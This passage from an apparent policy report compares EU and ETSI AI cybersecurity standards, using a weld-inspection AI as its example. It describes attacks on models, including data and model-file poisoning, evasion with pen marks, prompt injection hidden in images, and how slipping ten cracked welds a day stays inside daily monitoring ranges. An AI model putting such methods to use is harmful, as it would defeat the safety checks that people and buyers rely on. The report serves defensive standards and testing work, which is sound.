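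The wider definition of data poisoning could cover more than the drafters intended. The draft defines inference data as anything the model receives while in operation, including sensor data. A photograph of a weld is sensor data, so under a literal reading, marking the metal with a pen could count as data poisoning as well as evasion. Makers should record whether they have listed such an attack under poisoning or evasion, so that an assessor looks under the right heading.

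The draft defines adversarial examples and model evasion differently, which affects testing. An adversarial example must contain "a small perturbation" compared with a typical or expected input, while the definition of model evasion has no such limit.

| Change at the weld station | Adversarial example? | Model evasion? |
|---|---|---|
| Each colour value moves by at most 8 out of 255 | Yes | Yes |
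| A short pen stroke beside the crack | Depends on what "small" means | Yes |
| A bright lamp that washes out half the picture | Probably not | Yes |

All three changes can get a cracked weld through inspection, but only the pen and the lamp are practical for a subcontractor. But according to a note in the draft, adversarial attacks rely on adversarial examples, and the matching test clause is headed "Adversarial testing". A maker reading these passages narrowly might test only tiny pixel changes. The heading for the measures also names model evasion, which supports a broader reading, and a maker would be wise to test for both.

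The Act describes model poisoning in terms of pre-trained components used in training. The draft also includes manipulation of the model's parameters, architecture or training process, so it covers an intruder who swaps the parameter file on the maker's update server. Its definition of model theft covers both copying the model through queries and stealing the file.

The draft also defines "model flaw", which the Act does not. A model flaw is a weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation "that is exploited" to compromise the system. A note adds that flaws exist independently of attacks, which fits a clause with a heading for prevention better than the definition's literal wording does. Under that wording, a weakness would become a flaw only once someone exploited it, and a maker could put off the repair until then.

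The weld model learned to rely on a supplier's stamp, and it is unclear whether this shortcut meets the definition. The shortcut came from the training data, which the definition does not mention, although a note lists "insufficient constraints on model behaviour" among the causes. Configuration includes system prompts, so an assistant with a carelessly written prompt could have a model flaw even if its parameters are sound.

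### How objective are the "objective criteria"?

According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. Its introduction states that no one can eliminate all cybersecurity risks and that the draft does not guarantee protection against every possible attack. These statements are compatible because a criterion can tolerate some failures and still be objective, as long as two competent assessors would reach the same verdict on the same product.

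For example, a rule could require a label check to find at least one of ten planted false labels in 95% of trials. Two assessors who ran the trials would usually agree on whether the check passed, but they might disagree if the rule only required "adequate care" with labels.

The figures in such a rule matter as much as its form. Suppose the standard let each maker choose how many false labels to plant. A maker that planted 50 among the 500 photographs could relabel only 30 photographs and still find at least one planted label about 95% of the time. It could report the same success rate as a maker that relabelled 130, but its check would miss all ten of a contractor's false labels more than half the time.

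The table of contents doesn't show whether the draft sets figures like these. The draft's clause on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, which leaves little room for a threshold for every attack. Other clauses, including one called "Required outcomes", could contain some thresholds.

The allowance for alternative measures is harder to reconcile with the promise. Where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider can use another measure if the technical documentation justifies the choice. This flexibility has good reasons behind it. Some techniques, such as differential privacy, do not suit small sets of photographs, and defences quickly become outdated. If a standard had required one of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, makers might still have to install it after attackers had learned to get past it.

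But many providers will assess their own products, so the same company may both write and accept the justification. The draft's free text doesn't define "reasonably attainable", and some providers will read it as "affordable". Requiring the alternative to pass the same test as the measure it replaces would be a sensible safeguard. A provider could then choose a human inspector over adversarial training, but would have to show that marked, cracked welds still fail inspection.

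The Commission plans to judge the finished standards against a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under the checklist, the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests should be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. Requirements should also apply to the product, not to the company's competence or resources. The last criterion could be a problem for the draft, which covers "organizational" as well as technical solutions, though its annex on organisational controls contains only recommendations.

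In February 2025, about a dozen officials used the checklist to review all the drafts for the AI Act. They found problems with the drafts' level of detail, scope and structure, and with how the standards fitted together. The enquiry version of prEN 18282 came 15 months later, so it may have corrected some of them.

### Missed deadlines and a shorter route

In May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the AI standards by April 2025. They accepted the request but missed the deadline. In June 2025 the Commission updated the request and extended the deadline to August, which CEN and CENELEC also missed. When the new deadline passed, prEN 18282 was still more than eight months from its enquiry.

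European standards normally go through an enquiry and then a formal vote of the national members. In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC approved a faster procedure, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the members approve a draft in the enquiry, it can skip the formal vote. JTC 21 would then address comments from the enquiry only in the next version, which it would start preparing immediately after publication.

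If a national body pointed out during the enquiry that the definition of an adversarial example might exclude pen marks, the first version published under the faster route could still keep that definition. Manufacturers would then build their tests around it until the next version appeared.

CEN and CENELEC call the measures exceptional and temporary. They argue that companies urgently need the standards and that the boards had to balance speed against openness and consensus. The working groups still see each draft before the enquiry, which remains open to all interested parties. The boards aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026, but prEN 18282 would miss that target even if it met the January date in the catalogue.

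It is uncertain whether prEN 18282 will skip the formal vote. It is among the standards requested for the AI Act, which the measures cover, but the announcement does not name the six delayed drafts. The Lithuanian standards body's page for the CEN-CENELEC draft still lists a formal vote as the last stage.

The faster route could also take longer in the end if it leaves mistakes in the standard, because the Commission can refuse to cite a deficient standard but cannot rewrite its technical content. In its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission expressed concern about the delays and said it was considering guidance to fill the gap. It had no plans at that stage to write common specifications, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

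### Who can watch the drafting

That reply was part of an inquiry into how openly the standards are being written. Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil-society group, had complained in July 2025 that the Commission did not require JTC 21 to publish its members' names and interests or the minutes of its meetings. The group also argued that large technology companies dominate the work.

CEN and CENELEC answered that their internal rules keep working documents within the organisations taking part. They pointed to the public enquiry, and to a website and a newsletter about the AI standards, both of which go beyond their usual practice. Their code of conduct also forbids revealing participants' identity or affiliation without their consent. The newsletter, the ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), states that all current projects are confidential and refers readers who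 want details of a draft to their national standards body.

The Commission largely defended these rules. It argued that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which hold the rights to the experts' contributions and whose members sell the standards. It also argued that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude companies that make AI systems, and with them much of the technical knowledge. These reasons do not include a concern that openness would help attackers.

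The Commission addressed the question of dominance by citing a 2025 questionnaire in which civil-society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the results are on a platform that requires a login and the Commission has no official statistics. A count of experts also doesn't show who writes most of the text.

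Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and reviews the substance of standards before approving them. Anjinho still stressed that measures with a key role in applying EU law should be developed transparently. She made a series of suggestions and encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

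The law on public access to draft standards remains unsettled. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an overriding public interest justifies access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether the same applies to minutes, agendas and lists of participants. The Commission holds that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it.

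A small manufacturer should therefore be able to access the finished standard once the Commission has cited it. To see the full requirements of prEN 18282 before then, it has to buy the draft or take part through its national standards body.

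## The ETSI baseline standard and other voluntary frameworks

Companies that do not want to wait for prEN 18282 can already download a finished European standard on the same subject for free, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025). ETSI sets standards for telecommunications and computing and is one of the three European standards organisations that the EU recognises, with CEN and CENELEC. The standard applies to AI systems whether or not they are high-risk, but it is not meant for systems that academics build only for research.

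The ETSI standard began as a British government code of practice. Hall explains in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI* that the code drew on guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies. ETSI turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025, then consulted the national standards bodies of more than 30 European countries and adopted it as a European Standard that December. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the UK plans to update its code to match the standard, so a maker that sells in both markets should be able to work from one set of requirements.

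### Thirteen principles and 72 provisions

The ETSI standard has 13 principles, spread over five phases of a product's life, and 72 numbered provisions. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. A company can ignore a recommendation and still conform to the standard. The table counts a provision as a requirement if it contains at least one "shall".

| Phase | Subjects | Provisions | Requirements | Recommendations only |
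|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Staff training, secure design, threats, human oversight | 26 | 18 | 8 |
| Development | Assets, infrastructure, suppliers, documentation, testing | 31 | 22 | 9 |
| Deployment | Information and support for users | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | Updates and monitoring | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| End of life | Disposal of data and models | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 72 | 49 | 23 |

The standard is strictest about companies knowing what assets they have and where those assets came from. Six of the seven provisions on assets and all six on the supply chain are requirements, compared with three of the ten on testing and on monitoring a system's behaviour.

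Most provisions apply to developers, system operators or data custodians. Anyone who creates or adapts a model is a developer, so the term covers both the firm behind the base model and the maker of the weld station. The factory is the system operator. A data custodian controls who may use the data and protects its integrity. At the weld station, this might also be the factory. One company can have several roles. For example, a maker that installs and maintains its stations under contract is both a developer and a system operator.

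### What a company must do and what it should do

Several subjects have both a requirement and a recommendation, and the recommendation is often the part that deals with attacks.

| Subject | Required | Only recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Analyse threats and manage the risks | Include AI-specific attacks, such as data poisoning and membership inference |
| Inventory | List all assets and how they depend on each other | |
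| Recovery | Create, test and maintain a recovery plan for the AI system | Make sure a known good state can be restored |
| Interfaces (APIs) for outside customers | Apply controls against attacks, such as a limit on queries | Check that outputs do not let users reverse-engineer the model |
| Hashes | Publish them for model components that others receive | |
| Public training data | Record where the data came from and how the model uses them | Include the web address and the time of download |
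| Testing | Test every model and system before release, and again before deployment | Use independent testers with relevant skills |
| Monitoring | Log what the system and its users do | Analyse the logs and watch for changes in behaviour |

A manufacturer whose threat analysis covered only stolen passwords would fail to follow only a recommendation on threat modelling. But it would probably breach a separate requirement that developers and system operators ensure their systems withstand "adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". Nobody could meet that requirement literally. According to the standard itself, AI systems remain riskier than other systems even after a company has applied controls. This is hard to reconcile with the press release, in which ETSI (2026) quotes Scott Cadzow, who chairs its AI security committee, as promising organisations "full confidence"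 in their AI systems.

None of the 72 provisions specifies a maximum attack success rate, the number of test attempts or a time limit for recovery, so an assessor has to decide how much resistance is enough.

The provisions on recovery do not require a company to ensure that it can restore a known good state, but they require it to test its recovery plan. This narrows the gap, because a serious test would reveal if nobody had kept a clean parameter file, though just reading the plan aloud would not.

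The time of download matters because of the expired-domain attack that Carlini and colleagues demonstrated. If an attacker bought an expired domain in June and replaced its pictures, a maker that downloaded them in May has clean copies, but one that downloaded them in July does not. Without the date, neither maker can tell whether its copies are clean. The provision covers only public data. For photographs from a labelling contractor, the maker has to rely on a separate requirement to keep an audit trail of its models, datasets and prompts.

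Buyers also have duties. A system operator that uses a poorly documented model must be able to justify the choice in writing, for instance by explaining that there was no other supplier, and must assess the risk and add controls. Developers and system operators must also rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use. This is useful for a maker that downloads a free image model, because the AI Act gives the maker no right to ask how the developer trained it, though rerunning an accuracy test would still miss a well-made backdoor.

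Two requirements are relevant to prompt injection, although neither mentions it. The AI system may have only the permissions it needs on other systems, so the maintenance assistant should not be able to change the station's settings. Developers must also manage the risks of unused functions. If workers only type questions but the assistant's model also accepts pictures, an attacker could hide instructions in a picture, so the maker would be wise to switch off picture input.

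The standard only recommends independent testers, so a maker can conform by having the engineers who built a defence test it. This is risky, as Nasr and colleagues showed by breaking defences that had done well in their developers' own tests.

### Two firms with the same score

The April 2025 specification had the same structure, and ETSI (2025) advertised its 72 provisions as "trackable". Companies will be tempted to track the percentage they meet. Suppose all 72 apply to two makers of weld stations and each maker meets 58, or just over 80%.

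| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements met | 46 of 49 | 49 of 49 |
| Recommendations followed | 12 of 23 | 9 of 23 |
| Total | 58 of 72 | 58 of 72 |
| Missing requirements | The inventory, the recovery plan for AI systems, and disaster recovery plans that account for attacks on AI | None |

Then the developer of the base model announces that someone replaced the model file in March. Firm B finds 40 stations with the affected version in its inventory and restores an earlier model the next day. Firm A has to call its customers one by one and needs 15 days longer. If each station inspects 2,000 welds a day, the suspect model checks another 1.2 million welds in those 15 days.

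Giving requirements double weight would barely separate the firms, with Firm A scoring 86% and Firm B 88%. Firm A does not conform to the standard, because conformity requires meeting every requirement that applies. Its score on requirements alone is still 94%, which suggests only minor gaps.

Firm B's score can also mislead, because its 14 missing recommendations might include analysing logs, monitoring performance and hiring independent testers. The firm would then record everything, but nobody would read the records. Firm B recovered quickly because someone else raised the alarm. If the attacker is a subcontractor with a pen, there may be no one to do so.

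Provisions that don't apply also distort the score. The provision on API controls, for example, doesn't apply to a maker without an API for outside customers. If a company counts 12 provisions that don't apply as met, its score of 58 out of 72 should be 46 out of 60, or 77%. A buyer should ask for the list of unmet provisions instead of the percentage, and check it first for requirements and then for gaps that would let an attack go unnoticed.

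### Why a European Standard gives no presumption of conformity

EN 304 223 is a full European Standard, so national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standard. This obligation falls on those bodies, not on companies, and does not affect how a company proves that it complies with the AI Act.

Only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity. The European Commission must first request the standard, and it must then be cited in the Official Journal. In a May 2025 report on the AI Act, ETSI (2025) noted that a standards body "cannot simply choose to publish" a harmonised standard. The Commission sent its request for a standard on AI cybersecurity to CEN and CENELEC. According to the report, ETSI's committee had started no work in response.

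EVS (2025), Estonia's standards body, lists "None" under directives or regulations in its catalogue entry for EN 304 223. By contrast, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* links the CEN-CENELEC draft to the AI Act, although it marks the draft as not yet harmonised.

ETSI's *A world first* (2026) promises "alignment with European legislation, including the EU AI Act" and presents the standard as support for the Act's cybersecurity provisions. The standard may well align with the Act, and a maker can put its inventory, audit trail and test records into the technical documentation for a high-risk system. But the maker must still show how this evidence satisfies Article 15, whereas if it had followed a cited standard, an authority would have to disprove conformity.

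Following EN 304 223 could mislead a manufacturer in one respect. Under the standard, system operators should consider cost and the company's risk tolerance when choosing controls. The Commission's guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act does not let manufacturers base their risk assessment on either. The two texts address different parties, so they do not directly contradict each other, but a manufacturer that also operates its stations under contract should keep cost out of the risk assessment it makes as a manufacturer.

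ETSI's work could still gain legal weight indirectly. Experts from ETSI and the CEN-CENELEC committee can attend each other's related meetings, and ETSI sees no obstacle to the committee citing ETSI publications in the harmonised standards.

### Checking conformance, once or continuously

Because EN 304 223 sets no thresholds, much depends on how assessors check conformance with it. ETSI planned a companion specification, TS 104 216, on how to do this. The standard already cites it as guidance, but techUK described it in January 2026 as still in development. It was not among the four documents on ETSI's *TC SAI* page in July 2026, but the page may show only a selection, so it is unclear whether ETSI has since published it.

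A company should look for TS 104 216 in ETSI's free catalogue before paying for an assessment "against EN 304 223". Without a shared method, one assessor might run attacks against a station and another might only read the maker's test report, and both could issue the same certificate.

ETSI has published a method for repeated checks. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), or TS 104 008, is meant to replace occasional audits with automated ones that run throughout a system's life. It comes from ETSI's testing committee, is not tied to EN 304 223, and gives no presumption of conformity either. At the weld station, the process might look like this:

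1. The maker chooses the rules to check, for example its own limit on attacks with pen marks.
2. It identifies the risks and turns each rule into something a program can measure, such as the share of stored attacks that succeed.
3. Software collects the measurements during training and operation and keeps them as evidence.
4. The system's conformity status changes when a measurement crosses its limit, and the people who rely on that status receive a report.

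A company can run the process itself, let a third party assess the results, or seek certification. The specification includes two worked examples, one about personal data leaking from a support assistant and one about changing data in a demand forecast.

The approach suits products that change with every update, but frequent checks also produce frequent false alarms. Suppose a station inspects 2,000 welds a day and normally rejects 2%, or 40. By chance alone, the number will fall between 28 and 52 on about 95% of days. If any day outside that range counts as a failed check, the chance that a perfectly sound station fails at least once in 30 days is:

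1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%

A wider range of 20 to 60 covers about 99.9% of days and cuts that chance to about 3%, but it also lets an attacker get more cracked welds through unnoticed. A subcontractor who gets ten a day past the station lowers the daily rejects to about 30, which is inside both ranges. The monthly total would reveal the attack, since it would fall from about 1,200 to 900, while chance rarely moves it by more than 70. This works only if the welding quality stays the same, so if rejects drop, someone should cut open some parts before concluding that the welding has improved.

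### A catalogue, a guide and a set of layers

EN 304 223 sets out what a company should have in place but rarely explains how attacks work. For that, ETSI refers readers to other publications, which it describes as useful but not necessary for conformance. The standard lists the OWASP AI Exchange under ten of its 13 principles, MITRE ATLAS under five, an ENISA framework under four, and an older edition of the NIST catalogue under only one.

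| Framework | Purpose | A question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | Vocabulary | What do we call this attack? |
| MITRE ATLAS | Catalogue of techniques | What steps would an attacker take? |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Guidance | Which defences and tests suit this threat? |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance | What are the consequences, and how do we detect the attack? |
| ENISA's multilayer framework | Guidance | Which protections come first? |
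| EN 304 223 | Requirements | Have we done the minimum? |
| prEN 18282 | Requirements, in draft | Does this measure achieve its goal? |

MITRE ATLAS is modelled on ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of conventional attacks from the same American non-profit. It groups techniques by the attacker's aim at each stage, such as gaining access or avoiding detection. The attack on the weld station would involve gaining access to the physical environment, crafting an adversarial input and evading the model. Breaking the attack into steps helps the maker, who can interrupt any of them, for instance by controlling who handles the parts before inspection. However, a technique's inclusion in ATLAS does not indicate how often attackers use it, since some entries are based on research demonstrations.

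The OWASP AI Exchange is a free online guide that links each threat to possible defences and also covers testing. Its contributors keep revising it, which suits a field where defences quickly become outdated but makes the guide awkward to cite in a contract. A factory that requires its supplier to follow the guide should specify the date of the version it means.

ISO/IEC 27090 is the newest of these publications. ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026), the Serbian standards body's catalogue entry, gives its publication date as 14 October 2026. At the draft stage, ISO27001security expected the standard to spend about a page on each threat, covering what it is, its consequences, and how to detect and mitigate it. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090* reproduces the published standard's official abstract, which describes the contents as guidance. A supplier that advertises "compliance with ISO/IEC 27090"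 therefore tells the buyer little unless it explains which of the suggested measures it uses.

ENISA's 2023 framework has three layers. The first is conventional cybersecurity for the computers and networks around the model, the second deals with AI-specific threats, and the third adds practices for particular sectors, such as energy or health. This order makes sense for a small manufacturer, because adversarial training will not protect a parameter file on a server with a default password. Grosse and colleagues found that many real incidents stemmed from neglected basic security.

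Some provisions of EN 304 223 are easier to check than others. Hall describes its requirements as "clear, testable". That is fair for the duty to publish a policy on reporting vulnerabilities, because anyone can check whether the policy is online. It is less convincing where the standard calls for "appropriate measures" or "proportionate protections". Two assessors could disagree about whether the same encrypted parameter file is proportionately protected.

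### No EU certificate for AI components yet

The AI Act offers another way to show that a high-risk system is secure. Under Article 42, a system certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. The presumption applies only if the Official Journal has published the reference to the scheme.

The EU does not appear to have adopted a cybersecurity certification scheme specifically for AI components. Its first scheme, EUCC, certifies hardware and software in general, such as chips and firewalls. Under EUCC, a laboratory checks a product against its security target, a document that sets out the threats the product should resist and the functions that protect it.

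A weld station could in principle go through this process, but if its security target covered only logins and encrypted updates, the certificate would not show whether the station resists evasion attacks, such as pen marks on a cracked weld. The maker could add evasion to the target, but EUCC has no ready-made requirements for machine learning, so the maker and the laboratory would have to work out what to test. A buyer who sees an EUCC certificate on an AI product should read the security target before drawing any conclusion about the model.

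### Which attacks each framework covers

The table below compares how fully the frameworks address each attack. N means the framework names the attack, M means it requires a measure against it, T means it requires a test for it, and P means it sets a pass threshold. A lowercase letter marks a recommendation. A dash means the framework does not specifically address the attack, and a question mark means the point is unclear. A measure counts if it directly counters the attack, even if the provision does not name the attack.

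| Attack | EN 304 223 | prEN 18282 | ISO/IEC 27090 | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP AI Exchange | ENISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | N M | N M T P? | N m | N m | N m t | N m |
| Model poisoning | M | N M T P? | ? | N m | N m t | ? |
| Evasion | N M | N M T P? | ? | N m | N m t | N m |
| Confidentiality attacks | N M t | N M T P? | N m | N m | N m t | N m |
| Model flaws | – | N M T P? | ? | – | – | ? |
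| Prompt injection | N M t | N M T? P? | ? | N m | N m t | ? |

The letters for prEN 18282 are based on the headings in its free table of contents, and the final requirements may be weaker or stronger than those headings suggest.

EN 304 223 gets no capital T because it requires a security assessment before release but doesn't specify which attacks the assessment must include. A maker could satisfy the wording with a conventional penetration test, in which hired hackers try to break into the station's software, without ever putting a marked weld in front of the camera. Naming an attack in the standard also doesn't necessarily create a requirement to address it. The term "indirect prompt injection" appears in the introduction but in none of the 72 provisions.

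ATLAS and the AI Exchange, which have the most letters among the guidance columns, are voluntary. They are still the better place to start when designing a test, because they describe attacks in enough detail to try them.

No framework in the table is known to set a pass threshold for any attack, so a factory that buys a weld station has to set its own. Hall suggests using EN 304 223 in supplier requirements. A purchase contract could require the supplier to meet all the standard's applicable requirements and add a test of the buyer's own, in which independent testers mark 300 different cracked welds and the station must not pass any of them.
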